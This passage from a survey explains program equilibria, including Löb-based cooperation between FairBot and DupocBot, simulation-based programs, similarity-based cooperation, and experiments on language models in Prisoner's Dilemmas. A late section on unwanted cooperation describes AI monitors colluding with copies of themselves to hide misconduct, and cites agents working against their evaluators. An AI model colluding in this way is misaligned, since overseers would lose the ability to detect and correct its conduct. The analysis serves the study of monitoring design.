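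Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Suppose that two programmers have written FairBots independently. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the two programs one can prove that if B is provable then A is true, and that if A is provable then B is true. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, and both are true. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B". By Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B", and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

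This argument depends only on what each program does when it finds a proof, so the FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different proof systems, if those systems have enough theorems in common.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They compare FairBot's choice to that of a person with a cold deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could have mutated and made its host much sicker, which might have helped it spread, but it did not. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus has cooperated, yet nobody would go out and infect their friends in return. If the person cared about the virus, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

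The improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests.

The second test needs a stronger proof system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To predict this, PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot must in effect prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot do. Barasz and colleagues therefore run PrudentBot's second test in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with its own copy.

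There is also a proof that a program of this general type must refer to a third program in order to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. If such a program considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot, because both opponents provably cooperate with it and it has no other test to tell them apart.

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program someone could write an opponent that defects only against it. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard that PrudentBot might satisfy, but found obstacles to each natural candidate. They think PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents one might expect, but could not make that claim precise.

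### The same result with a limited search

No real program can search forever, so Critch and colleagues study a version of FairBot that stops looking for a proof after checking every text of up to k characters. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what two DupocBots would do against each other, around 95% said the programs would defect. Most reasoned that each program would have to prove that the other proves that it proves, and so on, until the search ran out.

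Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough. The proof follows that of Löb's theorem, but also keeps track of the lengths of proofs. Let A be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The code guarantees that if A has a proof of at most k characters, A is true. Let m be a length much smaller than k, for example (log k)².

1. Construct a statement B that is equivalent to "if B has a proof of at most m characters, then A".
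2. Suppose that B has a proof of at most m characters. Replacing B by its equivalent gives a proof of "if B has a proof of at most m characters, then A" that is only slightly longer.
3. The system can check the supposed proof of B. Writing out this check gives a proof that B has a proof of at most m characters. The check may be much longer than m, but for large k it is still much shorter than k.
4. Joining steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of A with fewer than k characters. DupocBot would find it and cooperate, so A is true.
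5. The system has now shown that if B has a proof of at most m characters, then A. This is equivalent to B, so the system has proved B.
6. The argument so far is the same for every large k. For a particular k, the proof of B therefore has a fixed length plus the characters needed to write k down, which number about log k. For large k that is less than m.
7. So B has a proof of at most m characters, and by step 4 A is true. This proof of A is also much shorter than k. Both DupocBots find it, and cooperate.

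In 2016, Critch proved the general theorem, a bounded version of Löb's theorem. It applies to any statement that would become true if a short enough proof of it existed. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate. Mutual defection looks equally consistent, but the theorem does not apply to "DupocBot defects against its copy", because a proof of defection would not make DupocBot do anything.

CupodBot reverses the rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. By the same theorem, two CupodBots with a large budget defect against each other, because a proof that they defect would cause them to defect. This happens even though CupodBot seems the kinder program, since it cooperates by default and never takes advantage of a cooperator. Against DefectBot, a CupodBot with a budget of 10 characters cooperates, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short, while one with a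 budget of a billion finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues warn that if two companies cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal, greater openness could lead each to expect the other to defect, and so to defect itself. They advise organisations to become more like DupocBot before revealing how they work.

DupocBot can also cooperate with programs different from itself. Critch proved that, given large enough budgets, any two programs cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Their budgets can differ, but the length of proof each accepts must grow with the length of the opponent's code. Critch and colleagues also describe randomized programs that cooperate with probability q when they find a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two of these programs play each other,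 the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 0.95.

These results revive the dispute about CDT. At the moment when a DupocBot prints its move, CDT recommends "defect", as it does for any program facing its copy. But Critch points out that a program that printed "defect" would not be DupocBot, so the other program would have read different code. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

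One practical objection is that the search would take too long. Checking every text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with k, and nobody has calculated how large k has to be. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs began by checking the proof above, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues left open how to build a DupocBot that finds its proof on an ordinary computer, and how different the two programs can be before cooperation fails.

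A more serious difficulty is that the opponent has to be a program one can prove things about. If the opponent's code is too tangled to analyse, DupocBot defects against it even if it reliably cooperates. This gives programmers a reason to write clear code, but it may rule out large neural networks altogether.

### Running the opponent instead

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run their opponents' code. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a simple way to keep two such programs from running each other forever. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

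When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but each has a chance e of ending the chain. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after 1/e runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate for certain, even if their values of e differ.

An opponent might try to profit from the unconditional cooperation. With the payoffs used here, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. The opponent's expected payoff is then:

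3[e + (1 − e)q] − q = 3e + (2 − 3e)q

If e is below 2/3, the opponent's average payoff rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating and getting 2. If e is exactly 2/3, it gets 2 whatever it does, and if e is higher, it does better by defecting. Two programs with e no higher than 2/3 are therefore a program equilibrium. In practice, e should be much smaller, because the program cooperates with DefectBot a fraction e of the time. If e is 0.01, DefectBot earns only 0.03 on average, but two copies of Oesterheld's program need chains of about 100 runs.

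DupocBot gives a stronger guarantee, because it never cooperates with a defector. But Oesterheld's program doesn't need proofs, and it can run a neural network as easily as any other opponent. It also responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike.

Simulating the other programs can fail when there are three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − e, each run starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. For e below one half this is more than one, and the simulations may multiply forever. A program could instead run one of the others at random, but Cooper and colleagues give an example in which this is not enough. In their game all three players get 6 if everyone cooperates, but player 2 can defect and get 11. If only player 1 punishes this, player 2 still gets 8. Player 2's payoff falls to 5, less than it gets by cooperating, only if player 3 also defects.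 The game treats players 2 and 3 alike, so player 1 has to know which of them defected first. If player 1's program runs only player 2's and that program defects, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. If there are none, it makes an opening move. If there are T, it simulates all the programs, itself included, on shortened versions of the list, with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front. The count is lower in each simulation, so the process must end. The results form a history of T rounds, to which the program responds as it would in a repeated game. A program cannot tell a shortened list from the original, so it cannot behave well in simulations and badly in the real game.

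If the programs share random numbers, this method can sustain almost every outcome that exact-copy tests can. If each program has only its own random numbers, the method can still do this in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and the three-player example. In other games it cannot sustain some of these outcomes, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can sustain them all without shared randomness. Nobody has yet determined exactly which outcomes remain possible.

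### Swapping cooperation and defection

The hardest questions arise when different proof-based programs play each other. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and CupodBot would cooperate, but could not prove it. CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, but this symmetry was not enough for a proof because the exchange doesn't extend to the proof system that both programs use. If statements about defection had slightly longer proofs, the two programs' proof searches would no longer mirror each other.

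Duclaux and colleagues settle the question by designing a symmetric proof system. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. They also design the system's names for programs so that the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

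Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs also swaps them in the outcome. Suppose DupocBot plays a against CupodBot, and CupodBot plays b. The swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, which now plays the opposite of a, and turns CupodBot into DupocBot. This is the same match with the players' places reversed, so CupodBot must still play b. Therefore b is the opposite of a, and exactly one of the two programs cooperates. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

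This proves the conjecture for only one proof system, whereas Critch and colleagues did not specify which system they meant. The conjecture would need another argument for a system that treated the two moves differently.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper, which says that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. Given a large enough budget, it defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. If there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is also provable, because its condition is provably false. DIMCID would find the proof of that statement and defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem, a short proof that it defects does exist. The proof DIMCID finds is spurious in the same way as the one in the five-and-ten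 problem.

The correction immediately answers another of the open problems in the earlier paper. Since DIMCID always defects, DupocBot defects against it.

CIMCIC does not have this fault. It searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would again make the "if" part false, but the whole statement would then be provable and CIMCIC would cooperate, contradicting the proof. This protects it in much the same way as the chicken rule would. Critch and colleagues showed that CIMCIC cooperates with a copy of itself and with DupocBot.

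Because even specialists make such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues formalized the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. Lean checks the proofs, so their correctness doesn't depend on who wrote them. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the proofs use has to examine only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean.

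More than half of the lines justify step 3 of the argument about DupocBot. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of a check grows in proportion to the length of the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the proof's length, which is enough for the theorem. But if m is (log k)², with logarithms to base 2, the bound on the check is (log k)³², which stays below k only once k is greater than 2²⁵⁶, roughly 10⁷⁷. A tighter choice of m would reduce this figure, and practical proof checkers are much more efficient than the bound, but the proof does not show that a search of feasible length would succeed.

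### How long is a proof that a search failed?

The Lean project covered twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. It determined the outcome for 69 pairs. The outcomes of the other nine depend on one unsolved problem in logic.

CupodTrollBot, for example, searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, the statement it is trying to prove is false, so it finds no proof and cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return if it can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Because CupodTrollBot cooperates only when its search fails, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that the statement CupodTrollBot is checking has no proof of at most k characters.

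Such proofs can exceed the length limit of the search they describe. For example, a program could search for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, and any proof that it defects must be longer than k characters.

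Unlike that program, CupodTrollBot was not built to cause trouble. The answer for CupodTrollBot depends on how long a proof system's proofs of its own limited consistency have to be. If the system contained a contradiction a little shorter than k, anything could be derived from that contradiction, including the false claim that DupocBot is CupodBot. Proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails therefore requires proving that the system has no contradiction shorter than about k.

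By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system cannot prove that it contains no contradiction of any length. For a fixed n, it can prove that it contains no contradiction of up to n characters, since there are only finitely many texts to check. A proof that checks them one by one would take far more than n characters, but a shorter proof may exist. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any such proof needs at least nᵋ characters for some positive ε. It is unknown whether about n characters are enough, a question Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. Both programs cooperate if DupocBot's proof fits within its budget; otherwise, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

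PrudentBot has the same difficulty, which Barasz and colleagues avoided by using a stronger proof system. For a program with a limited search, the only comparable fix is to raise the search limit. Raising DupocBot's limit would help here if CupodTrollBot's stayed lower, but when two programs each depend on the other's search failing, only one of them can have the higher limit.

Critch and colleagues had asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one, but its usefulness depends on the bounded consistency problem. If proofs of failure fit within the budget, it cooperates with its copy, DupocBot and CIMCIC, as its inventors intended. Otherwise, it defects against all fourteen programs the researchers tried it on, including its copy. Another of the listed problems, CupodBot against CIMCIC, remains unsolved for the same reason. CupodBot cannot defect against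 a cooperating CIMCIC, but the other three outcomes are still possible.

### Eight programs in competition

Once we know what each pair of programs does, we can ask which programs players would submit. Duclaux and colleagues chose eight programs and gave the proof-based ones the same large budget.

| Program | Cooperates if |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| TitForTatBot | the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
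| DBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | it finds no proof that the opponent defects against it |

The outcomes of two pairings, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot, depend on the bounded consistency problem. The main analysis assumes that proofs of failure do not fit within the budget.

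Players may choose among the programs at random, so there are infinitely many equilibria. All of them are combinations of 21 basic ones. In sixteen of these, both players always cooperate, and in four, both always defect. In the remaining one, each player picks CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both players cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average.

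In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. In one such equilibrium, each player chooses CooperateBot with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DupocBot with probability 1/9. All three programs cooperate with one another, so both players get 2. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, which also averages 2. A player who switched to OBot would get 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot, which again averages 2. If the probability of DupocBot were any lower, switching to at least one of DefectBot and OBot would average more than 2.

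The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that score higher become more common. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived in 955. These two benefit from DupocBot's presence, since DefectBot could invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot could invade a population of TitForTatBots. No program in the list can do better against a population of DupocBots than DupocBot does.

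The result holds up fairly well under other assumptions. If proofs of failure do fit within the budget, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. If one adds CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot, 97.5% do. But the researchers chose the eight programs, and a random mixture of them usually begins with many that reward cooperation. The simulation also doesn't penalise programs for the time they spend searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues had suggested such a penalty, which would favour TitForTatBot over DupocBot as long as there were few OBots to exploit it.

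### Choosing among the equilibria

These eight programs allow three levels of cooperation, but far more outcomes are possible when programs are unrestricted. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could get it by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Game theorists call this kind of result, which shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, a folk theorem.

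In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 0, since a player facing a defector does best by defecting. If the players cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂, player 1 gets 3p₂ − p₁ and player 2 gets 3p₁ − p₂. Any pair of probabilities that leaves neither player below 0 can be an equilibrium. For example, player 1's program might always cooperate while player 2's cooperates only a third of the time, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 about 2.67. To enforce this, each program defects unless the other is exactly the program it expects. Player 1 can't gain by submitting a different program, because player 2's program would then defect and player 1 would get at most 0.

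Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily fair or even likely. If one player submits a program that accepts only equal shares and the other submits one that accepts only the lopsided outcome, neither program finds the code it requires, so both defect.

Less demanding programs reduce this risk. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) collects several that each cooperate with their own kind, including DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and Oesterheld's program. When designers haven't consulted each other, different kinds of program also need to cooperate, and some do. For example, a DupocBot that can reason about chance should cooperate with Oesterheld's program. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, and Oesterheld's program would copy it, so Löb's theorem applies again.

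Critch and colleagues argue that choosing an equilibrium is no harder here than in ordinary game theory. Players can reach a Nash equilibrium in a single encounter only if each knows what the other expects, and if they can learn that much about each other, they could often reveal their programs instead. But the Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case, because mutual cooperation is an obvious goal. Barasz and colleagues found that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into bargaining problems without providing a way to solve them. In their example, three agents must agree by majority on how to divide a prize, or lose it. Any two of them could share the prize and leave the third with nothing, and they can't determine which two it should be by reading one another's code.

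## Agents with partial knowledge of each other, and language models

In a program game, each player can read all of the other's code, but few real agents know that much about each other. An agent may be able to question a deployed model without seeing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or it may know only that the same company trained them both. Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to such cases.

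### A belief in place of the code

In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a probability for each program it might be facing. A rule called a transparency map assigns a belief to each actual opponent. If the belief is always certain and correct, the game is an ordinary program game. If every opponent produces the same belief, the programs have no information about which opponent they face, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

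Each program then acts on its belief by working out which of the possible opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and adding up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total is at least α, which the researchers call its caution. For example, DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to facing another DupocBot, 0.3 to CooperateBot and 0.2 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8, and it cooperates if α is 0.8 but defects if α is 0.9. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector when it has the opponent's full code, but here it can, because the opponent may be DefectBot.

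Whether a program learns what its opponent will do matters more than how much it learns. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player submits and any belief it receives, the player could have submitted another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes any move the player likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, and neither chooses a program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. Suppose both programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 can switch to a program that looks the same to player 2 but defects. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so player 1 gets 3 instead of 2, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

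Knowing each other's maker, size and programming language gives two agents no basis for cooperating if a treacherous agent could have the same features. Passing a thousand tests also doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave on an input that was not among them. Tests deter betrayal only if the agent cannot distinguish them from real encounters, which AI systems can sometimes do.

### How much the programs need to know

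To see how cooperation depends on transparency, the researchers reused the eight programs and the payoffs from their study of full transparency. They tried two kinds of signal about the opponent's identity. Two programs are hard to tell apart under behavioural signals if they make the same moves against most opponents, and under syntactic signals if their code is similar. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. At each of nine levels of caution, the researchers raised transparency in steps of 0.01, calculating the equilibria and repeating the population simulations at each step.

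With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Less cautious programs need less information. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation appears at a transparency of 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. At a caution of 1, both kinds of signal have to identify the opponent exactly. Below these thresholds the populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they keep cycling.

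The suddenness is due in large part to the design. A program changes its move only when a total crosses α, and all the programs share the same α, so a small increase in transparency usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the whole game. As before, the results assume that proofs of failure do not fit within the programs' budgets. If they do, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always helps, since a more informative signal may also change the moves of programs that were already cooperating.

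### Cooperating with whatever is similar

An agent may not need a belief about every possible opponent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study pairs of agents that see a single number measuring how different they are from each other.

In the simplest example, each player submits only a threshold, and the player's agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is no higher than the threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each agent. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both agents always cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2.

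Suppose player 1 tries to defect a little more by lowering the threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most one half. The gap is now x. Player 1's agent cooperates if x plus the noise is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x. Player 2's agent cooperates with probability 1 − x. Player 1's expected payoff is then:

3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x

Player 1 gains something by cooperating less often but loses more because the other agent also cooperates less. Lowering the threshold further is worse still, and so is raising it, so it is an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1. This works because changing a threshold also changes the number that the opponent sees. But any other pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, as is mutual defection.

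With a suitable measure of difference, agents who see only a single number can sustain every outcome that they could under full transparency, including very unequal ones. Natural measures allow fewer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two moves, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They assume that the measure is symmetric between the players, that copies look at least as similar as any other pair, and that very dissimilar agents reveal little about themselves. Any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on then gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. This removes much of the bargaining problem that programs face when they read each other's code.

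Learning such policies is harder than proving that they exist. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. In 26 runs, the networks started from random points and took turns adjusting to each other. They generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26. Cooperating with similar agents helps only if the other agent already does the same, and a random network almost never does. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but later unlearned some of that cooperation. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

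### Telling language models how similar they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* assumes that the players are given a number measuring how similar they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* examines how language models respond to such a number and where it might come from. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers told nine models how similar they were to the other player, using percentages from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions at each level.

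| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defect at 0%, reach full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, falling to 0% at higher scores |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves throughout |

When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoffs and rarely about the players' joint welfare, so the cooperation was mostly self-interested.

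The researchers model this reasoning with a number b, the probability that the other player would make the same change of strategy. With the payoffs used earlier, a player considering a move away from mutual defection expects 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 from cooperating, which is better than 0 if b is above one-third. A player considering a move away from mutual cooperation expects 3(1 − b) from defecting, which is worse than 2 under the same condition. In the experiment's game the critical value was one half, so most of the models needed a somewhat higher score than the theory requires. When b is 0, the model gives ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, it matches how EDT treats an exact copy. A causal decision theorist would reject the calculation at any value of b.

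It also depends on what the other player does when the two don't match. The models usually assumed it would then defect, but a few assumed it would make the opposite move, which raises the critical value from one-third to two-thirds.

The models were much less sensitive to where the score came from. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In a further test, the researchers told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources, ranging from answers to moral dilemmas to coin tosses, but the source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma discounted agreement between coin tosses or die rolls, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

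Real similarity scores for the five models, from four companies, were between 62% and 99% on three of the four question sets the researchers used. On the fourth, a set of expert-level questions called Humanity's Last Exam, the models often gave different answers. When the researchers calculated similarity from those answers, the models nearly always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When each model instead judged its similarity to the other from the other's answers and explanations, the models found each other much more alike, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

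In principle, an agent could do without a score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that model themselves as part of the world, so an agent's own plans help it predict what similar agents will do. In this framework, cooperation between twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be an equilibrium. But similarity is a handicap when agents need to act differently, as when two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and one has to give way. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), language models that know they are playing themselves can use this knowledge to their advantage when the game rewards matching choices. When it rewards different choices, they tend to make the same one, because both reason from the same information and nothing breaks the tie.

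### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can also take part in program games directly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models understand strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88% of the time with the programs' names disguised and 84% with every name in the code scrambled, so it was relying mainly on the programs' logic. Newer models would presumably do better.

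They then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs and revise them over ten rounds, reading the opponent's previous program each time. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pair of programs played either ten moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coloured coins on a grid and can take coins at the other's expense. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. When the researchers simulated competition between the three types, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents.

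The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and relied on the record of play after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, often variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each match had ten moves, so a program could punish a defection without reading any code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether language models would find a program equilibrium in a single encounter.

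*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why such work uses programs instead of the networks themselves. A neural network may have millions of weights, and many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so one network can make little use of another's weights. In the paper's method, a language model writes its policy as ordinary code, reads the opponent's code, and improves its own code using its scores and the results of software tests. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, these tasks give players little incentive to defect.

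Both methods make the submitted program readable but leave the model that wrote it opaque. This is enough when the program makes the moves, but it doesn't help when the model acts directly, because the model may behave differently from the program even if it wrote the program honestly.

### What language models think of Newcomb's problem

If a model acts for itself, its own way of making decisions matters. In December 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what its copies or predictors do. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts their finding that more capable models were more likely to take one box. The current version of the question set, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Guessing gets 40%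 of the questions with correct answers right, according to the research group Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of those questions correctly.

Current models therefore understand these problems well, but that doesn't settle which theory they favour. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. When asked directly which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 answers, according to the essay *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*. Attitude questions can be hard to interpret. One asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her learning agent will end up following CDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but *Opus 4.7 Part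 1* points out that the question is obviously about other things as well.

Training can also change these attitudes. The essay on Kimi describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played Prisoner's Dilemmas against its own copies. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. The training method takes a group of 16 answers, scores each by how it would do on average against the other 15, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators among the other 15 and scores 2 × 7/15 − 1 ≈ −0.07, while each defector meets eight and scores 2 × 8/15 ≈ 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, although a group of cooperators would average 1 and a group of defectors would average 0. This happens because the method only compares answers within a group, so it doesn't reward the gain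 from all the copies changing together.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say CDT is the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers chose a simplified setting to make the effect easy to detect, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

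### When cooperation is unwanted

Suppose two AI agents check each other's work. Each can gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would prefer that neither reports than that both do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which staying silent is cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues call it collusion when agents coordinate on an outcome they prefer but that defeats the purpose of the arrangement. A designer who wants the agents to report each other would want to keep transparency below the thresholds. Real agents sometimes work together against their evaluators, as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described in August 2026.

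Using a second copy of a model to check the first is convenient, but copies also have the strongest reason to collude. An agent that follows EDT or FDT might ignore a flaw in its copy's plan because it expects the copy to do the same for it. Using models from different companies is at best a partial remedy if they are as similar as the scores above suggest. Letting a monitor read the other agent's reasoning helps it find misconduct, but might also persuade it that the two think alike.

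A designer who hides all useful information from two language models cannot conclude that they won't collude. By the theorem about undetectable deviations, collusion is not an equilibrium if each agent could betray the other without the other being able to tell. The theorem applies to neural networks as much as to toy programs, but it assumes that players choose their programs to get the best payoff, and nobody chose a language model's behaviour in that way. Some models cooperated based on coin tosses, a signal that should have made no difference.

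The results about toy programs are also hard to apply to language models. DupocBot cooperates because it can prove something about a short piece of code, and the eight programs have beliefs over a list that contains the actual opponent, but a language model has no such proof or list. Duclaux and colleagues expect collusion among language models to increase with transparency, but they have not tested this. They suggest using interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal computations, to find out which features of a model would let other agents predict it.

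Training models towards CDT, as happened with Kimi, might make copies more likely to report one another. It would also make them worse at cooperating when their users want them to, for instance when two people use copies of the same model to negotiate a deal.

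## Reflective oracles: agents that can predict agents like themselves

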